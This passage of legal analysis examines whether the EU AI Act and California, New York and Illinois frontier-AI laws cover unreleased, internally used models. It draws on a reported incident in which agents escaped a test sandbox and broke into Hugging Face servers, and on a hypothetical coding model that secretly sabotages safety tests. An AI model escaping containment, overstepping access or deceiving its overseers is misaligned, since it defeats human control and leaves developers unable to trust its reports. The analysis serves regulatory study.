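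*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the recent incidents. The argument that the Act does not cover an unreleased model begins with Article 2(1)(a), where the drafters gave two triggers for systems and one for models in a single sentence, presumably on purpose. A company that never supplies its model to anyone has not placed it on the market in any ordinary sense. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes some models used for research before release, though this exclusion raises its own problems.

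Pistillo suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that lawmakers may have seen no need to mention putting models into service because a model acts only through a system, so the rule for systems would have been enough. That is possible, but lawmakers could have put the sentence from recital 97 into an article to be sure.

The argument for coverage is probably weakest in its reliance on recital 97, since a recital cannot override an article. A developer would argue that Articles 3(9) and 3(10) require supply on a market, and that the recital cannot turn use by the developer's own staff into supply. The Commission would argue that the recital only clarifies what counts as supply when a company both builds the model and runs the system.

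The developer has an advantage in this dispute. If the court gives the recital weight, the developer can rely on its exclusion for internal processes. If the court disregards the recital, the developer loses that exclusion, but the Commission can no longer use the sentence that treats the model as placed on the market. Unless the Commission can rely on the broad reading of "placing on the market", it needs the court to accept that sentence and to find that the exclusion does not apply.

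Pistillo also argues that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, the most capable models would face the least regulation, because the Act would still apply to internal systems built on weaker, more specialised models. A court could avoid much of this oddity by excluding only the models and keeping the internal systems under the Act. Even then, the developer would escape the duties on systemic risk, which have no real equivalent in the rules for coding tools.

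The Commission's best reply may be that the Act addresses systemic risk. Recital 110 mentions risks from models that train other models, and the Code of Practice treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. The Code also calls for signatories to describe how they have used a model in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The Code cannot extend the Act, but these passages make it less likely that lawmakers and regulators were thinking only of customers. The Act more likely than not covers a model that staff in the EU use every day to build commercial products, though a court could reasonably decide otherwise.

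### If all the use takes place in California

Most of these arguments need some connection with Europe. A developer puts a system into service for its own use only if that use is "in the Union". If every user works in California, the developer has not done this, so there is no system through which the model could count as placed on the EU market under recital 97. The developer is not a deployer in the EU either. Having an office in Europe would not necessarily change this if nobody there used the system.

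The location of the weights matters much less. Under the guidelines, a provider can place a model on the EU market through a programming interface or a cloud service, without sending a copy to Europe. Engineers in Dublin who reach an American server over the company network are therefore probably using the system in the EU. Pistillo notes that it remains unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union", and some cases would be difficult, such as an American employee who logs in during a week in Paris.

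If all the users are in California, the Commission could still apply the rule on output. Code is a kind of content, so if an internal agent writes code that European staff install in a product, its output is used in the EU. The rule is less certain to apply if the agent generates training data in California, the developer trains a successor on that data there, and only the successor reaches Europe. The data is output, but it was used in California. A court would have to treat the successor's use in the EU as use of the older system's output, which would be a broad reading of the rule.

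Even if the output rule in Article 2(1)(c) clearly applied, it would bring only the AI system under the Act. The rule does not mention general-purpose models, so the Commission could not use it alone to impose the systemic-risk duties or to request measures against the model.

The ninth example in the Commission's guidelines does not expressly require the internal process to take place in the EU. If a process in California that uses the model is essential for a product the developer sells in Europe, the Commission might treat the model as placed on the EU market. But under the guidelines, the examples must be interpreted in line with the definitions in Article 3, which require supply on the Union market, and a developer that sells a product in Europe does not necessarily supply the model used to make it.

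The guidelines also cover a developer that supplies a model outside the EU to a company that then uses it in a system for the EU market. The developer normally becomes the model's provider under the Act. If it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, the other company becomes the provider instead. This passage concerns supply to another company, but it suggests that a developer that uses its model only internally and only in the United States could stay outside the Act by blocking access from Europe.

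### The two test cases

Whether the Act covers the incident model depends mostly on where its users worked and how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI ran it as an agent with tools, so it formed part of a system. If any of the few staff who used the model were in the EU, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had put the system into service there. If they were all in the United States, that argument fails, and so does the one from recital 97.

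Without European users, the intrusion itself would be a weak basis for applying the Act. The agents ran commands on other companies' servers, and the Commission could claim that their output was used in the EU if any of those servers were there. But Hugging Face suffered the effects of the commands rather than using them in any normal sense. The Commission could also argue that the agents affected the rights of people in the EU if they reached those people's private data. The model would then count as placed on the market because of a break-in that OpenAI did not plan, which a court would probably find strange.

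The Commission would have a better argument if OpenAI developed the incident model from the same pre-training run as a model it sells in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, the two would then count as one model that is already on the market. The incident model is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not show whether they share a pre-training run. If the incident model had its own pre-training run and no users in Europe, it was probably outside the Act altogether.

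The legal position of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the intrusion, is simpler. If OpenAI offers it in the EU, the Act covers it, and running it internally with fewer safeguards does not make it a different model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman said at a briefing on 11 September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, but that it would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

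The Commission's later actions do not show that it considers the incident model covered. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent them because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Both companies also sell models, so the AI Office can question them as providers without deciding whether the Act covers an unreleased model.

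The same caution applies to incident reports. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, concluded that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. They noted that OpenAI had told the AI Office about the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the intrusion might have been enough to require a report. The duty to report would be much less certain if a model from a separate pre-training run had acted alone in a purely American test.

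The hypothetical coding model has a stronger connection with Europe because forty engineers in Dublin use it. Their employer has put an AI system into service in the EU, even though the weights are in the United States. Under recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market. The managers would rely on the exclusion for internal processes, but the model writes code and produces training data for successors. If the developer sells software that the model helps to write, or plans to sell the successors, those processes are probably essential to providing a product. The Commission could also argue that the exclusion never applies to a model with systemic risk. It would have a reasonable but not certain case that the Act covers the model.

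If the managers then cut off the Dublin office to escape the Act, they might be too late. The model would already have been put into service, which happens at first use, and placed on the market, which happens when a provider first makes a model available. Under the guidelines, the duties on systemic risk apply throughout a model's lifecycle. The Act would probably not apply to the model if the developer had kept all use in California from the start and sent none of the model's output to Europe. The model would be just as misaligned, though, and its successors might later go on sale in Europe.

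## The EU exemptions for research and development

Even if internal use can bring a model under the EU AI Act, a developer may argue that its work was only research. Article 2(6) (the science exemption) exempts some systems and models from the Act entirely. Article 2(8) (the pre-release exemption) exempts a developer's work on a system or model before its release or first use. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, excludes some models used for research, so the duties for general-purpose models do not apply to them. The July 2026 amendments did not change either Article 2 exemption.

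### The science exemption

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts AI systems and models, and their output, if they are "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. An American company's system that qualifies therefore stays exempt even if its output is used in Europe.

On Pistillo's reading, the developer must have built the model for science and must use it only for science, so a general-purpose model that helps with a physics project does not qualify. But Recital 109 would exempt people who "develop or use" models for scientific research, which suggests that research use alone is enough. Pistillo rejects that reading because a recital cannot depart from the article.

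The exemption is less clear when a developer builds a special system for its biologists around a model it sells commercially. Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, so Pistillo suggests that the system might be exempt but not the model. The Commission would lose little power, because the duties on systemic risk apply to the model.

The article also does not specify when the exemption ends. Suppose a company builds and uses a model solely for science, then a year later lets its engineers write product code with it. The exemption probably ends when that second use begins, because the model no longer has a sole purpose. The company could argue that only the purpose at first use counts, but then any developer could exempt a model permanently by using it first for science.

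Some scholars worry that the Act gives researchers too little protection. Kostov (2026) argues that even a full exclusion of scientific research can seem insufficient if it covers only research with a "sole purpose". *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) argues that the Act's documentation and compliance duties could apply to AI researchers and hinder science. A frontier developer's lawyers could use both arguments to seek a broad reading of the research exemptions.

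### Scientific and product-oriented research

Recital 25 of the EU AI Act distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented research, testing and development". The Act applies to neither before a system or model is released or first used. After that, only systems and models made solely for scientific research remain exempt, so any other system is subject to the Act even when a company uses it in research and development.

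The Act defines neither kind of research. Pistillo raises the possibility that "scientific research" means science in general and does not include research on AI.

Pistillo draws a working definition from REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction and exempts scientific research from some of its rules. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments or analysis "under controlled conditions" with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research is scientific work related to developing a product or further developing a substance. In its guidance, the European Chemicals Agency gives the example of scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. The agency considers conditions controlled if the laboratory has measures to limit the exposure of people and the environment, such as letting only qualified staff handle the substance.

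Pistillo draws two tests from REACH, one of scale and one of purpose, and applies them to AI. Several kinds of work would count as scientific:

- Researchers train "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw, to study the flaw in a controlled setting. In one experiment they gave a model a hidden backdoor and checked whether safety training removed it.
- In mechanistic interpretability, researchers reverse-engineer a network's computations. OpenAI trained models resembling the outdated GPT-2 with most of their weights forced to zero, which made their inner workings easier to follow.
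- Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute built a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies.

Pistillo's examples of product-oriented research are reinforcement-learning methods that patch weaknesses in current AI systems and ways to use graphics processors more efficiently.

These examples are fairly easy to classify, but much safety research would be harder, because a developer that learns how to remove a flaw from a model organism will probably want to use the method in its next product.

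The test of scale works poorly for very large scientific projects. Pistillo mentions the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. One of the papers announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson there had around 3,000 authors. The collider is far beyond laboratory scale, but its purpose is pure science. Advanced AI models may soon support projects of that size, and a strict limit on scale would deny those models the exemption.

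It may make more sense to keep REACH's requirement of controlled conditions and drop its limit on quantity. As Pistillo notes, an accident in a properly controlled experiment is likely to do less damage, which may be why the law regulates such experiments less. A developer whose agents can reach the internet would then struggle to claim the exemption, even if its research were scientific. But the AI Act does not mention controlled conditions, and a court might hesitate to borrow the requirement from a law on chemicals.

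The test of purpose has a different weakness, because basic findings often end up in products. Pistillo imagines an AI system that invents and tests a new way for models to learn, which its developer later adopts for the next generation of models. If later adoption counted, nobody could tell at the time whether the research was exempt, but if it never counted, a company could claim that most of its exploratory work was scientific research. A court could instead look at what the company planned when it put the system into service, using budgets, release schedules and records of who received the results, although the Commission would still depend heavily on the company's own documents.

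Michèle Finck's article *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025), which Pistillo cites on the sole-purpose requirement, draws a parallel with EU data protection law. Recital 159 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls for a broad reading of scientific research that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research, and it sets no limit on scale. If the AI Act used the same meaning, much of what a frontier developer's research staff do could count as scientific.

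Chemicals law seems a closer comparison than the GDPR. The GDPR still applies to research, with some rules relaxed, whereas the AI Act's science exemption removes all of the Act's rules, so a broad reading of it would have much larger effects. Recital 25 of the AI Act also distinguishes product-oriented research from science, while recital 159 of the GDPR does not.

According to a Commission notice reproduced in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on the exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8), especially for pre-clinical research and product development.

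### Work before release or first use

The pre-release exemption in Article 2(8) covers work on a model, unlike the science exemption, which depends on what people use the model for. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a system or model until the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo notes that it is unclear whether this includes every stage of development, from early experiments through pre-training to later fine-tuning.

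The exemption for a system ends at first use, including a developer's own use in the EU. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a public summary of the Act, describes the exempt work as happening before a system or model is "released on the market". A developer could quote this to argue that internal use does not end the exemption, but a website summary cannot override the article.

The date of first use may be hard to establish. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can change internal systems continuously, because they have no customers who need stable versions. If a company gives its staff an early snapshot of a model for everyday work while training continues, it has probably put a system into service, so the later training no longer comes before first use. The company could argue that each snapshot belongs to a new system with its own exemption, which would be plausible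 after a major redesign but not after a week of fine-tuning.

Work exempt under Article 2(8) must still comply with other EU law, so the exemption is no defence to a data protection claim or a hacking charge. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

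### The carve-out in the definition of a model

Article 3(63) excludes AI models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before their provider places them on the market. Huxiu calls this exclusion fatal in light of the July incident and attributes it to early lawmakers who had a finished, static model in mind.

A developer would argue that a model it never sells is always "before" the market, so the exemption never ends. The Commission could answer that "before" assumes a later launch, so a model with no planned launch does not qualify. Winning that point alone would not help the Commission much, because the model would then count as a general-purpose AI model, but its developer would have no duties until it had placed the model on the market.

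The dispute therefore returns to recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer puts a system containing it into service. The developer could object that this is circular, because recital 97 concerns general-purpose AI models and Article 3(63) excludes models in research use from that category. The Commission would answer that first use in a system places the model on the market and ends the research exemption at the same moment. That answer seems right for a model doing ordinary work, but it is weaker for a model that only researchers use.

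The words "used for" are also ambiguous. They could refer to a model that engineers are still developing, or to a finished model that helps them develop something else. On the second reading, a coding model used to train its successor would be used for "development" and might stay exempt. Recital 97 counts against this, because it limits the exemption to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, and few coding models are used only for those activities.

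### Duties that cover a model's whole life

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to a model's development before release, which seems to conflict with the Act's duties on systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, release and use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run. As Pistillo notes, signatories of the Code of Practice agree to assess risk throughout the lifecycle, including before release. They also agree to go ahead with developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

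Pistillo separates whether the Act covers a model from what the provider of a covered model must do before release. This suggests that the provisions could be reconciled if the duties took effect when the provider placed the model on the market, but also covered how it had handled risk since pre-training.

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in September. It has good reason to assess the risks in March, because after the launch the AI Office can ask for the March records, and the Commission could fine the developer if there are none. The developer might object that the fine penalises exempt work, but the Commission could reply that the breach was launching a model without the required assessment.

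The Commission probably could not stop the work in March, when the exemption still applied. The Code's commitment not to proceed covers that period, but signing the Code is voluntary.

The duties may never take effect for a model that the developer does not intend to release, unless internal use counts as placing it on the market.

The pre-release exemption and the carve-out no longer apply if the research model comes from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale. The Commission's guidelines treat the two as one model that has already been released, so the duties apply to new experiments with it. The developer could still claim the science exemption, but it would struggle to show that it had built the model only for science.

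### From experiment to successor

The hypothetical coding model shows where each exemption might end. Suppose its developer pre-trained it in January to test a new design for future products and evaluated it in a sandbox in March. In May, engineers in California and Dublin began using it for daily coding. In July, it started generating training data for its successor.

| Stage | Science exemption, Article 2(6) | Pre-release exemption, Article 2(8) | Carve-out, Article 3(63) |
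|---|---|---|---|
| January: experiment | Probably unavailable | Applies | Applies |
| March: evaluation | Probably unavailable | Applies | Applies |
| May: daily coding | Unavailable | Ends for the system at first use in Dublin | Ends if this use places the model on the market |
| July: training a successor | Unavailable | Protects work on the successor | Does not return once it has ended |

The science exemption probably never applied, because the developer was testing the design for use in products. Even if the January experiment had been purely scientific, the exemption would have ended by May, when engineers began using the model to write commercial code.

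The pre-release exemption ends for the coding system in May, because the Dublin engineers have put it to its intended use. The exemption ends for the model only if that use also places the model on the market. If it does, taking the model back to the laboratory would not restore the exemption or the carve-out.

In July the developer has a new argument. Building the successor is development work before release, so the developer could claim that Article 2(8) covers all of it, including the older model's part. Recital 25 is a good answer, because it keeps systems used for research and development under the Act. The successor can therefore be exempt while the system that helps to build it is not. However, the relevant sentence in recital 25 mentions only systems, so the Commission would still need recital 97 to apply the Act to the older model.

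The date of the audit therefore matters. If the developer had discovered in March that the model weakened safety tests, the Commission probably could not have ordered it under the Act to address the fault. By July, the research exemptions would be a poor defence for the managers who kept the model running.

### The incident model

The model that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was evaluating it. Constantin reported that, according to lawyers, the EU's research exemption covers such testing.

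The science exemption is a weak defence for OpenAI. The company called the model a research prototype and planned no release, which helps its case. But it had trained the model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, which are both useful in commercial products. Under Pistillo's criteria, a model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol does not look like a laboratory experiment. OpenAI did run its tests in a sandbox, but the conditions were poorly controlled by 7 July, when it resumed testing although it had already seen agents reach the internet.

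The pre-release exemption fits better, since Article 2(8) expressly covers testing. The main difficulty for OpenAI is that a few researchers used the model. If the model's intended purpose was research and any of those researchers worked in the EU, the tests may no longer count as work before first use.

The Commission could also argue that the agents were operating in real-world conditions, because they attacked real servers. This argument would probably fail, because OpenAI had set up a simulated exercise and was not checking whether a system met the Act's requirements. Even if it succeeded, it would not help the Commission much, because the Act's detailed rules on real-world testing are for high-risk systems.

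OpenAI's best protection is probably the exemption in Article 3(63), which covers research use as well as testing. The exemption applies unless the incident model shares a pre-training run with a model on sale in the EU, or its use by researchers in the EU counts as placing it on the market. The incident model was therefore probably exempt during the intrusion.

If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, neither the carve-out nor the pre-release exemption covered it. The systemic-risk duties could then apply to GPT-5.6 Sol but not to the incident model, which played the larger part in the intrusion.

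The AI Office is nevertheless asking about testing. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first information requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. If a company reports unsafe tests of an exempt model, the AI Office would have no power under the Act to stop them.

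## US state laws that require reports on internal use

OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so California could regulate the incident model even if the EU AI Act did not cover it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) expressly addresses models that a developer uses only internally, and had been in effect for six months when the intrusion began. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require developers to explain how they manage the risks of internal use and to report on those risks to the state. None of the laws lets an authority order a developer to stop using a model or delete it.

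### Who must comply

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text of the law, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so extra training can turn an existing model into a frontier model.

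A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, whether or not the model is released. However, most of the duties on internal use apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions in funding and no sales could train the most capable model in the world and owe none of these duties. Product-safety law is a poor fit for internal models because it depends on a market, and the revenue threshold brings back some of that dependence.

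A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. To "deploy" a model means to make it "available to a third party", except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report.

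New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same definitions. New York's law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it may not apply to a model that a company trains and uses entirely in California.

### Duties on internal use

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. Three of the ten required topics directly concern internal models:

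- how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally";
- how it protects "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering;
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

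California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither state sets a level of risk at which the developer must stop using a model, so any such limit comes from the framework the developer writes.

Every three months, a large developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. In California these summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, and the developer can choose a different reasonable schedule. In New York they will go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule. Because the duty covers only assessments that exist, a developer that carried out none in a quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarise.

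Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". Most of the listed events involve serious harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The exception is a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, which developers must report even if it causes no harm. The duty applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

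California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours from when they have reasonable grounds to believe one has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only large ones face penalties for failing to do so.

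### Penalties and court orders

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
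| Power to order a stop or deletion | None | None | None |

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The grounds include failing to send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk and not following the company's own framework. The New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out lawsuits by private parties.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. A state might count several violations in one episode, but the total penalty would probably still cost the developer less than delaying its next model.

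SB 53 mentions injunctions only in its whistleblower provisions, which let an employee ask a court for protection against retaliation. However, all three laws state that they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop any unlawful business practice, and courts treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice. The attorney general could therefore seek an injunction against a developer that breaks SB 53.

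The developer would object that lawmakers chose a capped penalty for these breaches, so the state cannot get a stronger remedy through another statute. The state seems to have the better argument, because SB 53 expressly preserves other remedies and its clause on who may sue concerns only the civil penalty.

The court's order would depend on the breach. If a developer had not sent its quarterly summary, the court could order it to send one. If the developer's framework promised not to use a model internally until certain safeguards were in place, the court could enforce that promise, which would pause the internal use. A court could enforce little in a vague framework, so a cautious company has a reason to avoid firm commitments. An order to delete a model would be very hard to justify on this basis unless the developer had promised deletion.

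### Registration in New York and Illinois

From 2027, New York and Illinois will have one rule that prohibits running an unregistered model, even internally: a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the scheme's running costs. In a commentary, Huxiu interprets the word "develop" in the Illinois law as a sign that regulation is moving into the research stage, but notes that the main disclosure duties still depend on deployment.

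The prohibition is weak because neither law provides for rejecting a statement on the ground that a model is dangerous. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, main owners and contacts, but the laws do not require it to list the company's models. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees it owes. New York's attorney general could probably also ask a court to stop the unregistered activity under the state's general law against persistent illegality in business, but the developer could end the dispute by filing the statement.

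Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2027 as the start date for registration and the whistleblower rules, and 2028 for the framework and audit duties. The Act sets no later date for incident reports or the summaries on internal use, so those duties appear to start in 2027 too.

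### The ban that New York removed

The first version of the RAISE Act went further and would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that they modeled the amendments on California's law.

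The amendment repealed the entire original article and replaced it with one that contains no such ban. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original was due to take effect about a week earlier, 90 days after it became law, so the ban may technically have been in force for a few days. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, and has lower fines.

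Restoring the ban word for word would not help a regulator stop a purely internal model, because under the new definition of "deploy" the ban would cover only models that a developer makes available to third parties. But it would give New York a legal standard for unacceptable risk that the developer had not written itself.

### How a state learns about an internal model

In January 2026 Kwon and Casper compared SB 53 and the RAISE Act with the EU's rules and a proposed federal law. They identified three gaps that could leave internal models without oversight: unclear scope, fixed checks on models that keep changing, and regulators' dependence on information that only the developer has.

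Neither California nor New York defines the word "extensively" in its law, which leaves the law's scope partly unclear. The word could refer to how many people use a model, how long they have used it, how deeply it is built into other systems or how far the company relies on its output. It appears only in the provision on reviewing safeguards before internal use, so the ambiguity does not affect the duties to manage the risks of internal use and to send summaries. However, the laws also leave "internal use" undefined, and a developer could claim that testing a model is not using it.

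The second gap is in timing, because both state laws let the developer decide which changes to a system are large enough to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January and changes throughout February with daily fine-tuning, new tools and new workflows. By March the system may have very different abilities, but the developer could treat each change as minor.

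Suppose a company sends California a summary on 31 March, when its internal coding model can read the company's code but cannot change it. In April, engineers fine-tune the model on that code. In May, they let it edit the code and launch training runs, and in June they put it in charge of a group of other agents. The next summary is due on 30 June. Until then, the state's latest information describes a model with far less access than the one in use. The June summary will not include the underlying test results either.

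If OpenAI had sent summaries on 30 June and 30 September, the Hugging Face incident would have fallen between them, from the resumption of tests through the break-in to the model's shutdown. The model's behaviour may also have changed during training. According to Huxiu, outside security experts found that OpenAI let training continue after staff noticed the agents' messages to each other, and that the continued training built the habit of messaging into the model's weights.

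More frequent reports would help only if the developer knew what to report. A duty to immediately report changes such as giving a model internet access might not have helped in this case either, because the agents obtained that access themselves.

Kwon and Casper call the information problem circular. To show that a law applies to a model, a regulator needs to know how much computation went into it, what it can do and how the company uses it. But the regulator often cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. User complaints and independent studies provide other evidence about models on sale, but there is almost no such evidence about internal models. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site.

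The problem is less severe for well-known companies. California knows that OpenAI trains frontier models, and its attorney general has a general power to issue investigative subpoenas. But officials need a reason to investigate and some idea of what to ask for. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand documents. A company that has never released a product could be much harder to find.

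Registration would help to find such a company if its revenue were above $500 million, but it would not show which models the company runs. New York's office may be able to get that information, because the RAISE Act allows it to consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could try to require a list of internal models above a certain size, although developers might argue that only the legislature can add such a duty. The same rulemaking power would be a poor basis for stop orders, since it concerns implementing the Act and gathering information.

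Whistleblowers could tell a state about a specific model. California and Illinois protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In California, they can report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe the company has broken SB 53, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

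These protections don't cover an ordinary engineer who notices a problem, but California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report violations of SB 53. Kwon and Casper point out that such rules work only if someone recognises the danger, understands that it matters legally and accepts the risk to their career.

Illinois will also require an annual audit, which neither of the other states does. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the framework and transparency duties, so it could reveal that a developer skipped its own review before using a model internally, but it would not necessarily test the model. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a model "is deployed" plus five years. This sets no clear period for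 a model that the company never deploys, which suggests that lawmakers mainly had released models in mind.

### The hypothetical coding model

If the hypothetical developer's revenue exceeds $500 million and its coding model is above the computing threshold, SB 53 applies to the developer in full. Its engineers use the model every day, which is extensive use on any sensible reading, so its framework must explain how the company reviewed the safeguards before allowing that use.

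The audit is probably reportable. The model's hidden sabotage of safety tests is close to the statute's description of deceiving a developer to subvert its controls. The sabotage happened during ordinary work, so the exception for evaluations does not apply.

The managers would dispute that this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, since nobody has been hurt and no particular disaster is expected. The state could answer that the model is disabling the tests meant to catch a dangerous successor. That seems enough to require a report, but a company would have a reasonable argument for not reporting.

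A regulator is therefore more likely to learn about this model without asking under SB 53 than under the EU AI Act. If the managers report within 15 days, the Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. If they do not, the staff who carried out the audit could go to the attorney general, since they probably count as protected employees.

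SB 53 still would not allow California to order the company to switch the model off. If the company had promised in its framework to suspend any model that deceives its overseers, keeping this one running would violate the law. The attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million and, under the Unfair Competition Law, an injunction to make the company keep its promise. If the company had made no such promise, the managers could report the problem and keep using the model without violating SB 53.

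The New York and Illinois laws may not apply even in 2027. They would cover the company if it trained or ran the model partly in those states, for example in a data centre outside Chicago. New York's law might also apply if an engineer used the model remotely from Manhattan, because the model would arguably be operating "in part" in New York.

### The incident model and California's response

SB 53 probably also covered the incident model, since a model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol is likely to exceed the law's computing threshold. If so, OpenAI's framework had to cover the model's internal use. It is less clear whether OpenAI used the model "extensively". Only a few researchers worked with it, but California alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack.

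It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion. The known harm involved no deaths or injuries and seems far below $1 billion in damage, which leaves only the category of deceptive models. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because the ExploitGym test was not designed to make the agents deceive OpenAI. But breaking out of a sandbox is not necessarily deception, and OpenAI could argue that the agents exploited a technical weakness without misleading anyone.

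If the intrusion qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August, two weeks after the public learned of the attack. A report on the behaviour that staff saw in late May would have been more useful. If that behaviour had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by about mid-June, several weeks before the intrusion. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

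Several states acted after the attack became public, including some without a frontier AI law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that Pennsylvania had joined the group of fifteen states that had written to the company. According to the announcement, OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. That may be loose wording, but under SB 53, whether OpenAI owed a transparency report depends on whether it released the model or lost control of it.

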